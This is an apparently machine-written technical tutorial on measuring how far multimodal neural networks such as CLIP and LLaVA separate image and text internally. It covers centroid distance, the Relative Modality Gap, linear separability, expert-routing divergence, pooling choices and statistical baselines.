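# Measuring how far a multimodal network separates its modalities internally

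## What it means for modalities to be separated inside a network

A multimodal network is a neural network that takes in more than one kind of input, or modality. The usual combination is images and text, though some systems add speech or video. The network converts each input into vectors (lists of numbers, often thousands of entries long) and passes these through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them further, to produce an output. The layers may handle the vectors from a photograph and those from a sentence in much the same way or may keep them apart, and the output alone rarely shows which.

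Researchers therefore measure separation inside the network. They compute distances between vectors, compare how images and texts arrange the same set of examples, identify which parts of the network each modality uses, or remove a part and check which abilities suffer. These four families of metrics often lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Much of the disagreement arises because "separated" can mean four different things, and each family tests only one of them. Defining these meanings precisely requires knowing how the networks are structured and where measurements can be taken.

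### One photograph through three designs

Suppose the photograph shows a dog on a beach and the caption reads "a dog runs along the beach". The two are paired inputs, which means they come from different modalities and have matching content.

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), has two encoders, networks that each condense an input into a vector. The image encoder processes the photograph. The text encoder processes the caption as a string of tokens (the word fragments into which software cuts a text), and the last layer's vector at the closing token represents the whole caption. The image and caption vectors may have different numbers of entries. A learned matrix for each modality then projects them into a space of common dimension, and rescaling each to a length of one gives the two embeddings. Training runs on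 batches of N image-text pairs (N is 32,768 for CLIP) and raises the similarity of the N true pairs while lowering that of the N² − N wrong combinations. The training objective depends only on how these similarities compare with one another, so the dog photograph has to lie closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, but not at any particular distance from it.

A different design feeds the image to a language model, here a decoder, which takes a sequence of token vectors and predicts the next token, as the models behind chatbots do. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA this way, connecting CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes the steps. Software crops the photograph to a square and cuts it into 576 patches, and the encoder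 produces one vector per patch. An adapter then converts each vector to the size the language model uses for words. The 576 visual tokens go in front of the text tokens, and the decoder processes them all as one sequence. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the image at this stage as a short run of "visual words".

In the original LLaVA, the adapter was a single matrix. Liu and colleagues first trained only that matrix, on 595,000 image-text pairs, with the encoder and the language model frozen, then trained the matrix and the language model together. The photograph has its own encoder, but after the adapter it goes through the same layers as the caption, with the same weights. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is the network's vector for that token at that depth. The dog photograph has 576 of these vectors per layer and the caption perhaps ten, whereas CLIP's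 final output had one vector for each.

Newer models vary this scheme in ways that affect measurement. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a merger that compresses each 2×2 block of image features into one visual token. The model also takes features from three levels of the image encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three decoder layers. The decoder's input therefore lacks some of the visual information, and changes in the image tokens over those early layers reflect both new input and the decoder's own processing. The 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has no image encoder, so metrics defined on encoder outputs can't be applied to it. It uses one matrix multiplication to map patches of 48×48 pixels directly into the language model's embedding space, and adds coordinates to preserve their positions.

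The remaining design changes the decoder's layers. In an ordinary, or dense, decoder each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes every token on its own. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward block with many parallel ones, the experts, and adds a router that scores the experts for each token and picks the k highest. In the survey *Positioning the Role of Mixture-of-Expert in Multimodal Learning*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a formula which, in slightly simpler symbols, reads

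output = h + Σ gₑ fₑ(h), summed over the k chosen experts,

where h is the token's vector, fₑ is the computation of expert e and gₑ is the weight that the router gives it.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) studied three such models in *Lit Up but Not Needed*. One of them, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, has 48 of these layers with 128 experts each, and its router picks 8 experts per token in each layer, or 384 selections per token in total. That comes to nearly half a million selections for the dog photograph, at the model's maximum of 1,280 image tokens, and 3,840 for a ten-token caption. Every selection can be inspected. But some feed-forward computation isn't routed, so routing statistics don't cover it. Kimi-VL has two shared experts that process every token, and the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 runs a dense block alongside the experts.

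A model can also combine these designs. LLaVA contains CLIP's image encoder, and Qwen3-VL comes in dense and mixture-of-experts versions of the same architecture. *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* (2022) trains a mixture-of-experts network with a contrastive objective like CLIP's. The measurements a researcher can make depend less on what the design is called than on which of the following places exist in the model.

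| Place | What one obtains there | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Inside or at the end of an encoder | Vectors that only one modality has shaped | CLIP (both sides); LLaVA and Qwen3-VL (image side) |
| Adapter output | Visual tokens of the same size as word vectors | LLaVA, Qwen3-VL |
| Final embedding | One unit-length vector per input | CLIP |
| Hidden state after a decoder layer | One vector per token, at every depth | All the decoders |
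| Router | The chosen experts and their weights, per token and layer | Mixture-of-experts layers |
| Output | A similarity score or an answer | Every model |

### Notation and basic quantities

Let X and Y be two matrices with n rows each. Row i of X is the vector for the i-th photograph, and row i of Y is the vector for its caption. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) uses the same layout to compare two models or two layers, with matching rows computed from identical inputs. Inputs from two modalities cannot be identical, so the comparison here relies on pairs that match imperfectly. For example, the caption for a photo of a dog on a beach might leave out the dog's breed and the colour of the sand. Some of the difference between X and Y will reflect this missing content rather than anything the network does.

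The mean of the rows of X, also called the centroid, is the average vector:

x̄ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ

The variance says how widely the rows scatter. For vectors it is the average squared distance from the mean:

Var(X) = (1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of u and v is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For embeddings of length one, such as CLIP's, the denominator is 1, so the cosine equals the dot product.

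Routing requires a different measure because an expert is a category, not a position in space. Let M be the modality of a token and E the expert chosen for it in a given layer. A router usually picks several experts per token, so each pick counts as one observation. Ge and colleagues therefore define P(e | image) as the fraction of image-token selections in a layer that go to expert e, and define P(e | text) the same way. This gives each modality a probability distribution over the layer's experts.

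The entropy of a distribution P measures how spread out it is:

H(P) = −Σ pₑ log₂ pₑ

*On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) explains the entropy of P as the smallest average number of bits per entry that a code needs to record a list of draws from P. If every image token went to the same expert, there would be nothing to record, and the entropy would be 0. If image tokens spread evenly over 128 experts, the entropy would be 7 bits, since 2⁷ = 128.

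Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions, P and Q. Mix them half and half, take the entropy of the mixture, and subtract the average of the two separate entropies:

JSD(P, Q) = H(½P + ½Q) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. For a case in between, suppose a layer has three experts, image tokens divide evenly between the first and second, and text tokens divide evenly between the second and third. Each distribution has an entropy of 1 bit. Their mixture puts a quarter, a half and a quarter of its weight on the three experts, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits, so the divergence is 0.5 bits. The cosmology paper *Comparing cosmic web classifiers using information theory* (2016) shows that the divergence is also the information that a draw from the mixture carries about which distribution it came from. In the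 three-expert layer, with equal numbers of image and text tokens, half of all tokens go to an expert that identifies their modality, which gives 1 bit, and half go to the shared expert, which gives 0 bits, for an average of 0.5 bits.

### Four claims that "separated" can express

The most literal claim is that the rows of X lie in one region of the space and the rows of Y in another, whatever the photographs and captions are about. Distance metrics test this, for example by measuring how far apart x̄ and ȳ are, or by training a simple classifier to predict the modality from the vector. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found this kind of separation in CLIP and named it the modality gap. The claim only makes sense where both modalities have vectors in a common space. CLIP's final embeddings and a decoder's hidden states meet this condition, but the outputs of two unrelated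 encoders do not.

Separation can also mean that the modalities arrange the same examples differently. In this sense, only the relations within each matrix matter, not the positions of X and Y. If the dog photograph lies near a photograph of a wolf and far from one of a teapot, the question is whether the three captions are arranged the same way. Metrics of representational similarity, of which CKA (centered kernel alignment) is the best known, score how similar the two arrangements are. Any such metric requires deciding which differences to disregard. Klabunde and colleagues list the usual candidates, including rotating a whole set of vectors, rescaling it and shifting it by a constant. They call a metric invariant to a transformation if the transformation leaves the score unchanged. Many of these metrics also accept matrices with different numbers of columns, so they can compare two encoders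 that share no space.

A third meaning is that the modalities pass through different components. This is always true in CLIP, since a photograph never enters the text encoder. In a dense decoder, every token goes through every block, so whole blocks cannot be separated by modality. Where a router chooses the components, separation has to be measured, and the metrics measure how strongly the expert E depends on the modality M. *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* reported that some experts came to specialise in one modality and others to process both, although the training did not explicitly enforce any specialisation. In the three decoders that Ge and colleagues examined, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between image and text routing was 0.2 to 0.5 bits in every layer, which is substantial by the standard of the three-expert example but well short of complete separation. Engineers already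 use such routing statistics to decide which experts to fine-tune and which to prune.

Finally, "separated" may mean that the model's behaviour depends on different components for different modalities, so that removing one component makes it worse at questions about images and removing another makes it worse at text. Testing this directly requires an intervention such as ablation, in which the researcher removes or replaces part of the computation and compares the model's answers with those of the intact model. A component may be needed to read a street sign in a photograph but not to tell whether the photograph contains a dog, so a claim about what "vision" depends on is supported only for the tasks tested.

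None of these four claims implies any of the others. A component can be heavily used without being necessary, so routing is not enough to establish behaviour, though that is the most tempting inference to make. An expert that receives no text tokens cannot matter for a text-only task, but it need not matter for images either. Ge and colleagues found many experts that receive image tokens preferentially and yet are not needed for vision tasks. Inferring behaviour from representations is no safer because, as Klabunde and colleagues note for pairs of models, similar outputs can arise from dissimilar representations. If one paper reports that a decoder merges its modalities and another that it keeps them apart, both may be right, because the first may describe the hidden states in a middle layer and the second the experts in that same layer.

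## Choosing inputs, positions and baselines

Besides modality, photographs and captions differ in encoder, level of detail and number of tokens. Any of these differences can look like separation by modality, so a researcher has to choose inputs, token positions and baselines before choosing a metric.

### Two encoders differ even on the same data

Since CLIP has one encoder per modality, any systematic difference between the encoders looks like a difference between images and text. Liang and colleagues showed that such a difference exists before training begins. They initialized one network architecture with 25 different sets of random weights and ran each copy on the same data from COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. The embeddings from each copy formed a narrow cone of similar directions, and the 25 cones were all distinct. The same happened with image networks, text networks and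 inputs of pure noise.

The cones form because layers with nonlinear activation functions make vectors point in more similar directions. In an untrained ResNet, a common image network, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99. The random starting weights largely determine the cone's direction, so embeddings from two encoders with different starting weights begin far apart, whatever the inputs.

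To see whether training removes this initial gap, Liang and colleagues trained two CLIP models on COCO and measured the centroid distance, the Euclidean distance between the mean embeddings of the two modalities. In the model that started from ordinary random weights, the distance rose from 1.19 to 1.30 during training. In the other model, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which cut the starting distance to 0.04. Training then raised it to 0.75. The final gap therefore comes partly from the starting weights and partly from training.

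That second model still had images on one side and text on the other. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, put images on both sides. They made two variants of each handwritten digit in the EMNIST dataset by random rotation, cropping, colour changes and added noise, and gave one variant to each of two small encoders. The encoders had the same architecture and starting weights, so they began with no gap. Training then updated each encoder's weights separately, using a contrastive loss like CLIP's.

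The outcome depended on the temperature, the number by which the loss divides cosine similarities before comparing them, so a low temperature magnifies small differences. At a temperature of 0.01, training drove the centroids 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier could tell with 100% accuracy which encoder had produced an embedding. The distance fell to 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09 and stayed about there at higher ones. Around the same temperature, the classifier's accuracy dropped steeply to about 50%, or chance. CLIP adjusts its temperature during training and ends at 0.01.

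Mager and colleagues explain the effect with an approximation. Let aᵢⱼ be the cosine between the i-th output of one encoder and the j-th output of the other, and let τ be the temperature. When τ is very small, the loss for item i is roughly

(maxⱼ aᵢⱼ − aᵢᵢ) / τ

This is zero if the true match has the highest similarity. If a wrong match scores higher and the encoders cannot correct the ranking, training can still lower the loss by making all the similarities nearly equal, which shrinks the numerator. The similarities become nearly equal when one encoder's outputs form a tight cluster at some distance from the other's.

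A gap in CLIP therefore does not by itself show that the model treats pictures and words differently. The cleanest control is to train two encoders the same way on a single modality, which requires an extra training run. Without that control, the gap is most safely described as a difference between two encoders.

A decoder's shared weights weaken the confound but don't remove it, because the image tokens come from an adapter and usually an image encoder. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the mean image token and the mean text token were almost at right angles when they entered a frozen language model (cosine 0.02), and they grew more similar with depth. The adapter and the word vectors produce the separation at the input, so the decoder is responsible only for the change over the following layers.

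### What the caption leaves out

If the images are holiday photographs and the texts are news articles, a classifier can tell them apart by topic. Pairing each photograph with its own caption removes this difference. To find out how much topic contributes, a researcher can measure separation on these pairs, then on the same photographs with unpaired texts of similar length. Any increase comes from content or style, since the modalities are the same in both comparisons.

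Paired images and captions still differ in how much detail they contain. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) varied this imbalance using generated images of digits with five attributes: stroke thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. They kept the images the same but changed the captions, which named the digit and from one attribute (such as "5-large") to all five. They trained small CLIP models on each version, with three random seeds. The modality gap narrowed as the captions named more attributes, and with all five, training closed even a large initial gap.

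They repeated the test on CC12M, a dataset of captioned web images, with about 9.3 million pairs per pass through the data. They trained one model on full captions, another on a randomly chosen half of each caption, and a third on a random continuous quarter. Fuller captions again gave a smaller gap. Cutting a caption also makes it shorter and often ungrammatical, so this experiment isolates the effect of missing information less cleanly than the digit experiment does.

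Removing badly matched pairs from the training data had a similar effect. Among CLIP models trained on one large pool of web data, the centroid distance on COCO was 0.90 without filtering and 0.80 with filtering by CLIP score. Filtering also changes the size and subject matter of the data, so this is weaker evidence than the caption experiments.

Schrodi and colleagues also ran a version without text, in which two image encoders started from identical weights and trained on 2,048 COCO photographs. When both encoders received identical images, the centroid distance ended at 0.058. When the second encoder received a randomly cropped image half the time, the distance ended at 0.265, even though the final measurement used uncropped images.

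This helps to interpret the EMNIST experiment, where the two variants of a digit had different rotations, crops and noise, so neither encoder had complete information about the other's input. The results of Mager and colleagues, who attribute the gap to the loss, are compatible with those of Schrodi and colleagues, who attribute it to the data. At low temperature, the loss favours a gap when perfect matching is impossible, and missing information makes it impossible.

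Matching the broad category isn't enough either. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning*, found that making two modalities less compatible widened the gap even when the categories still matched. A photograph of a running dog and a general text about dogs would probably be a poor pair.

Schrodi and colleagues changed the captions during training. A researcher measuring a finished model can change them only at test time, which shows how sensitive the measurement is to caption detail but not why the gap arose. COCO has five captions for each photograph, so one can compare a single caption with all five joined together. One can also pair two captions of the same photograph to get a comparison within one modality. These captions differ in content much as a photograph and a caption do, though less, so their similarity shows how far imperfect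 matching alone can lower a score.

### From many tokens to one comparison

If every token in a decoder has equal weight, LLaVA's 576 image tokens outweigh a ten-token caption by more than fifty to one. The same imbalance distorts counts of routing selections. To avoid this, a researcher can either reduce each input to one vector (the mean over its tokens or the hidden state of the last one) or sample equal numbers of tokens from each modality.

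Mean pooling uses every token, but a mean over 576 tokens is usually less noisy than a mean over ten, so photographs may cluster more tightly for that reason alone. A few extreme tokens can also dominate the mean. Many networks have sink tokens, which receive a large share of attention although they contain little about the input. In a decoder, their hidden states often have very large values in a few fixed dimensions. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports such values in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, both for some image tokens and for the token that opens every sequence. In a speech model, *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found sink tokens that closely resembled the opening token and one another.

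Image encoders have sinks too. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) averaged the high-norm tokens from CLIP's image encoder for each of 1,000 random images. The averages were almost the same for every image, with cosine similarities above 0.99.

Sinks can distort a comparison in either direction. If the text mean includes the opening token and the image mean includes visual sinks, their shared extreme dimensions make the two means look alike. If the researcher drops the opening token but keeps the visual sinks, the same dimensions push the means apart. Rescaling every token to length one before averaging, as in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, limits the influence of sinks. Computing the metric with and without sinks shows how much they matter. *Mind the Spike* (2026) distinguishes tokens that are extreme when they enter the decoder from those that become extreme inside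 it. The second kind could cause a sudden jump in a layer-by-layer curve.

Last-token pooling suits a causal decoder because each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token has access to the whole input. In *M3DR* (2025), a document-retrieval model built on Gemma 3 was tested on NDCG@5, which measures the quality of the top five results. It scored 49.31 with last-token pooling and 35.85 with mean pooling.

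But the advantage of averaging depends on which tokens are averaged. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, ran 1,024 captions through the language model Qwen3-14B and used CKA to score how closely the arrangement of the captions matched that of their photographs in an image encoder. Averaging over the prompt's tokens did no better than the best single tokens near its end. Averaging over 128 tokens that the model generated about the scene beat any individual token and scored 0.410, compared with 0.184 for the averaged prompt. A pooling method that scores well on retrieval or alignment may still measure separation poorly, so a claim of separation is safer if it holds under more than one method.

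Per-token measurement needs no pooling. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) used 10,000 captioned photographs from Flickr30k and took the text vector from a randomly chosen text position at every layer. Image and text tokens grew more similar with depth in LLaVA but stayed at right angles in Chameleon, a model that generates both images and text. Single tokens vary more than averages, so per-token measurement needs many inputs.

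Context affects all three approaches. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) points out that text tokens can draw on image tokens through attention, but image tokens cannot draw on the text that follows them. If a caption comes after its photograph in the same sequence, the caption's hidden states may resemble the photograph's because they have taken information from it. Running the photograph and the caption separately prevents this. In a small test with the word "dog", the same paper found concepts common to images and text in image tokens at deep layers. These tokens had never attended to any text, so the similarity cannot have come from the caption.

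A researcher studying how a model combines a photograph and its caption has to put both in the same sequence. They can then place the caption after its own photograph and after an unrelated one, and compare the results.

Input length may also matter. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaces words in a question with images and calls the resulting loss of accuracy a "modality gap", which is a different quantity from a displacement between embeddings. In its control for input length, accuracy stayed within 1.0 percentage point of text-only performance, so length alone couldn't explain the loss. Measuring hidden states requires a similar control, for example captions padded with neutral text.

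Chat models surround every input with a template that includes turn markers, markers around the image and sometimes a fixed instruction. These tokens come from the text vocabulary but are not part of the caption, and they are the same for every input. They should have their own label, such as "template", and be left out of both modalities' averages. With ten caption tokens and ten template tokens, counting the template as text would mean that half of the text average came from tokens that never vary, and captions would look more alike than they are.

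The template also has to be the same for both modalities, because fixed words can change hidden states. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of an answer, alignment with the photographs rose sharply, although the phrase mentions nothing in the scene. Templated prompts often end in a marker, in which case last-token pooling uses the marker's hidden state. This is legitimate, since that state may summarise the whole input, but both modalities should then end in the same marker.

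Labels for the remaining tokens should follow the input's form. A street sign in a photograph counts as image. ASCII art, a picture made of text characters, counts as text, so it is useful for testing whether a model responds to visual content or to token type.

### What to compare the result with

No single baseline works for every metric, because each one removes a different relation from the data.

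| Baseline | How to compute it | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one modality | Divide the photographs at random and measure one half against the other | The separation that sampling noise produces |
| Untrained weights | Run the same inputs through the same architecture with several sets of random weights | The separation present before training |
| Shuffled modality labels | Swap "image" and "text" at random within pairs and recompute | The distance or accuracy when the label contains no information |
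| Shuffled pairs | Give each photograph a randomly chosen caption from the set | The similarity of arrangement when content doesn't correspond |

The split-half baseline is necessary because, as *Mind the Gap No More* (2026) notes, sampling variance keeps a measured gap above zero in any finite sample, even when the underlying means are equal. For two independent samples of n vectors from the same distribution, the expected squared distance between the means is 2·Var/n. If the vectors have length one, Var equals one minus the average cosine between them. With an average cosine of 0.5 and 100 inputs per sample, the expected squared distance is 0.01, or a distance of about 0.1. With 5,000 inputs per sample, the distance is about 0.014. A centroid distance of 0.07 would therefore be evidence of a gap with 5,000 inputs per sample but not with 100. For the same reason, the two halves have to be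 as large as the image and text samples in the main comparison.

Comparing a network with an untrained version of itself shows whether training changed the separation. The untrained CLIP that Liang and colleagues started from already had a centroid distance of 1.19, so a distance of 1.0 after training would mean that training had brought the modalities closer. One random network isn't enough for this comparison, because each set of random weights produces a different cone of embeddings.

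Centroid distance and the accuracy of a modality classifier require a baseline with shuffled modality labels. Shuffling pairs leaves both sets of vectors unchanged, so it has no effect on either metric. When the unit of analysis is a token, shuffling should assign one label to each whole input, so that all of a photograph's tokens get the same label.

Shuffled pairs provide the baseline for metrics such as CKA, whose chance level can be well above zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, keep X fixed, permute the rows of Y K times, and compute

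p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real pairing) / (K + 1).

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Reporting the highest score over many layers inflates the result, because two 48-layer networks have 2,304 layer pairs and the best of them will score well by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the search for the maximum within every shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does the same and applies each permutation to all layers of a model at once, which preserves the relations between its layers.

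### Held-out data and independent inputs

Some metrics first find a direction, such as the line from one centroid to the other, and then measure how well it separates the modalities. Using the same data for both steps makes noise look like separation. Suppose two groups of n vectors come from the same distribution, with equal scatter in all d dimensions. Along the line between their sample means, the groups will lie about √(2d/n) standard deviations apart. For 100 vectors per group in 512 dimensions, that is 3.2 standard deviations. On new data, the expected difference along that line is zero. A linear classifier has the same problem, because it can usually fit any labels perfectly when there are more dimensions than inputs.

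The remedy is to estimate the direction on one set of inputs and test it on another. The layer, threshold and number of dimensions should also be chosen using the first set. A photograph and all its captions should go into the same set, or the test will include content the classifier was trained on. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, takes a similar precaution. It grouped neurons by similarity of response, then measured agreement between the neural data and artificial networks on eight separate images, so that the grouping could not create the agreement.

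Uncertainty estimates have to treat each input, rather than each token, as the unit of sampling. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* computes its layer-by-layer cosines from 18 photographs. If each photograph supplied 576 tokens, there would be 10,368 hidden states, but they would not be independent, because tokens from one photograph share its content and lighting and influence one another through attention. A standard formula for clustered samples gives the effective sample size as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the total number of tokens, m is the number per photograph and ρ is the correlation between tokens from the same photograph. Even a modest ρ of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size to about 177, and a ρ of 0.5 reduces it to about 36.

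A bootstrap handles this without an estimate of ρ. The researcher draws photographs at random with replacement, each with all its tokens and captions, until the sample is as large as the original, then recomputes the metric. The spread over a thousand such samples shows how much the result depends on the choice of photographs. The bootstrap doesn't measure how much the result would change if the model were trained again. That requires several training runs, such as the three that Liang and colleagues used.

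Speech and video need a different kind of shuffle because neighbouring segments resemble each other, and shuffling them one by one destroys that resemblance as well as the pairing. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), which analyses recordings of brain activity, instead shifts one whole sequence in time relative to the other and wraps the end round to the beginning. This breaks the pairing but keeps almost all neighbours together. A recording with n segments allows only n − 1 shifts, so a short recording cannot yield a very small p-value.

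## Measuring how far apart image and text embeddings lie

Distances are easiest to measure between CLIP's final embeddings, because each input has a single vector of length one. The metrics differ in how much of the data they use. Centroid distance depends only on the two means, while the Relative Modality Gap also depends on the spread of the vectors and on which caption belongs to which photograph. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two modalities apart depends on how much the two sets overlap, and energy distance and similar measures compare the whole distributions. All of these metrics can be applied to a decoder's hidden states, but this takes extra care because the lengths of the hidden-state vectors change from layer to layer.

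### Centroid distance

The centroid distance is

D = ‖x̄ − ȳ‖

Liang and colleagues obtained 0.82 for CLIP on 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO. The largest possible value for unit vectors is 2, which requires all images to share one point and all texts to share the opposite one. Expanding the square shows what the value depends on:

D² = ‖x̄‖² + ‖ȳ‖² − 2 x̄·ȳ

Here x̄·ȳ is the average cosine similarity over all image-text pairs, matched or not, and ‖x̄‖² is the average over all image-image pairs, including each image paired with itself. D is therefore large when embeddings are more similar within each modality than across the two.

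The choice of dataset affects D through these first two terms, so centroid distances from different datasets are not comparable. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings* (Restrepo, Martins and colleagues, 2026) reports the length of the centroid, R, for four models on eight datasets. An R near 1 means the vectors lie in a narrow cone. For CLIP on Fakeddit, a collection of genuine and fake news posts, R was 0.65 for images and 0.75 for texts. On BRSET, which pairs photographs of retinas with patient data, both values were about 0.99. If the image and text centroids were at right angles in both cases, D would be 0.99 on Fakeddit and 1.39 on BRSET, only because retinas resemble one another more than news pictures do.

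R also determines the sampling floor, the distance that noise alone would produce, because a set of unit vectors has variance V = 1 − R². As in the split-half baseline, the expected squared distance is 2V/n, or the sum of the two variances divided by n if they differ. For CLIP on COCO-QA, a set of photographs with questions, the R values reported by Restrepo and colleagues imply a variance of 0.52 for images and 0.27 for texts. With 5,000 inputs of each kind, the floor is √(0.80/5,000), or about 0.013, so a distance of 0.82 is far too large to be noise. The floor is usually somewhat lower for paired inputs, because a sample with too many photographs of dogs also has too many texts about dogs, which shifts the two means together.

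Some published values may be squared. Liang and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, Restrepo and colleagues, and Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*) all define the distance without squaring it. The exception is *It's Not a Modality Gap* (Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, 2024), whose formula squares the distance. But the paper gives the range as 0 to 2, which fits the unsquared version, since the square can reach 4. The difference matters most for small values. For example, a squared distance of 0.06 corresponds to an unsquared distance of 0.24.

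### The Relative Modality Gap

A distance of 0.8 separates two tight clusters completely but may leave two diffuse ones overlapping. One way to take spread into account is to compute the share of the total variance that lies between the modalities. With equal numbers of images and texts, and V now standing for the average of their two variances, this share is

η = D² / (D² + 4V)

At D = 0.8, η is 0.24 if V is 0.5 and 0.76 if V is 0.05. For CLIP, the distance of 0.82 and the variances above give an η of roughly 0.3, although the distance and the variances come from different texts.

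Schrodi and colleagues proposed a measure that takes both spread and pairing into account, the Relative Modality Gap (RMG). It uses the cosine dissimilarity d(u, v) = (1 − cos(u, v))/2, which runs from 0 to 1:

RMG = P / (W + P)

P = (1/N) Σ d(xᵢ, yᵢ)

W = [Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)] / (2N(N − 1)), summed over all i ≠ j

P is the mean dissimilarity between a photograph and its own caption, and W is the mean dissimilarity between different inputs of the same modality. Adding the two within-modality means instead of averaging them gives a lower RMG, so anyone reporting RMG should state how they computed W.

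RMG is 0 only if every photograph coincides with its caption. At 0.5, a photograph is as far from its own caption as two random inputs of the same modality are from each other, and above 0.5 it is farther. Shuffling the pairs gives a baseline, which for unit vectors in large samples is (1 + η)/2. This is 0.5 when the centroids coincide and rises as they move apart. The correct pairing normally gives a lower RMG, because captions lie closer to their own photographs than to others. RMG combines the displacement of the modalities with the poor matching of individual pairs, and reporting it for both the shuffled and correct pairings separates the two effects.

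An example from Schrodi and colleagues shows why this is necessary. If images and texts occupy the same region of the sphere, but one set is rotated within it so that captions lie far from their photographs, the centroid distance is close to zero while RMG can be high. They present this as a weakness of centroid distance, but it is equally a reason not to treat a high RMG as proof that the modalities occupy different regions.

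The two metrics can also rank trained models differently. Schrodi and colleagues computed both for CLIP models trained on web datasets that differed in size and filtering. A model trained on the unfiltered medium-sized pool had an RMG of 0.537 on COCO and a centroid distance of 0.77. One trained on a filtered version of the largest pool had a slightly smaller RMG, 0.531, but a clearly larger centroid distance, 0.85.

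RMG uses cosines instead of Euclidean distance, but this does not solve one of the problems its inventors raise, that Euclidean distance is sensitive to a few coordinates with extreme differences. For unit vectors, ‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cos(u, v)), so any coordinate that dominates the distance also dominates the cosine.

### Linear separability

Linear separability is the held-out accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts the modality from the embedding. Fahim and colleagues train the classifier on 80% of the data and test it on the remaining 20%. With equal numbers of images and texts, chance accuracy is 50%. If the data include all five COCO captions for each photograph, a classifier that always predicts "text" scores 83%, so the classes need equal weight.

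Accuracy depends on the distance between the means relative to the scatter. Suppose both modalities have normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ along one axis, their means are 0.8 apart on that axis, and they are identical in every other respect. The best boundary is halfway between the means, and the accuracy is Φ(0.8/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 this is Φ(4), or 99.997%. With σ = 1.0 it is Φ(0.4), or about 66%. The centroid distance is the same in both cases. (The second case cannot occur with unit vectors, which have a total variance of at most 1, but it can with hidden states.)

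In many dimensions, a linear classifier can also use whichever direction best separates the modalities. If both modalities have covariance matrix Σ and their means are x̄ and ȳ, that direction is Σ⁻¹(x̄ − ȳ), which gives more weight to directions in which the embeddings vary little. A small difference between the means in such a direction can then be enough for perfect classification.

Fahim and colleagues replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and gave both encoders the same 2,048 COCO photographs, so each pair was two copies of one image. They also shifted the second encoder's embeddings so that the two centroids coincided at the start, when a classifier for telling the two sets of embeddings apart scored 50%. After 1,200 epochs, the contrastive loss had fallen from 4.83 to 0.00 and the reported centroid distance was only 0.06, but the classifier's accuracy was 100%. If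 each encoder's embeddings were normally distributed along the separating direction, 99.9% accuracy would require a standard deviation of about 0.01, or 0.04 if the reported 0.06 is a squared distance.

Other experiments gave similar distances but quite different accuracies. When Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with extra loss terms that spread the embeddings out and pulled pairs together, the centroid distance on COCO was 0.08 and the accuracy 73%. In the EMNIST experiment of Mager and colleagues, the distance was 0.07 and the accuracy about 50%. Centroid distances this small are therefore almost useless for judging whether the modalities overlap.

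Very few coordinates may be enough to separate image and text embeddings perfectly. Schrodi and colleagues compared the mean of each CLIP embedding coordinate for images and texts from COCO. Most coordinates had similar means in both modalities, but a few differed greatly. The coordinate with the largest mean for images and the one with the largest mean for texts were together enough to separate all the images from all the texts. Each varied widely within one modality and hardly at all within the other. With thousands of points, chance would not produce a perfect split using two coordinates, although picking the best two out of several hundred can exaggerate separation in a small sample.

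This result depends on the coordinate axes. Rotating all the embeddings together would preserve every distance and cosine but could spread the difference over hundreds of coordinates. The result also does not show whether the other coordinates contain information about modality. Training a classifier on only those coordinates would test this.

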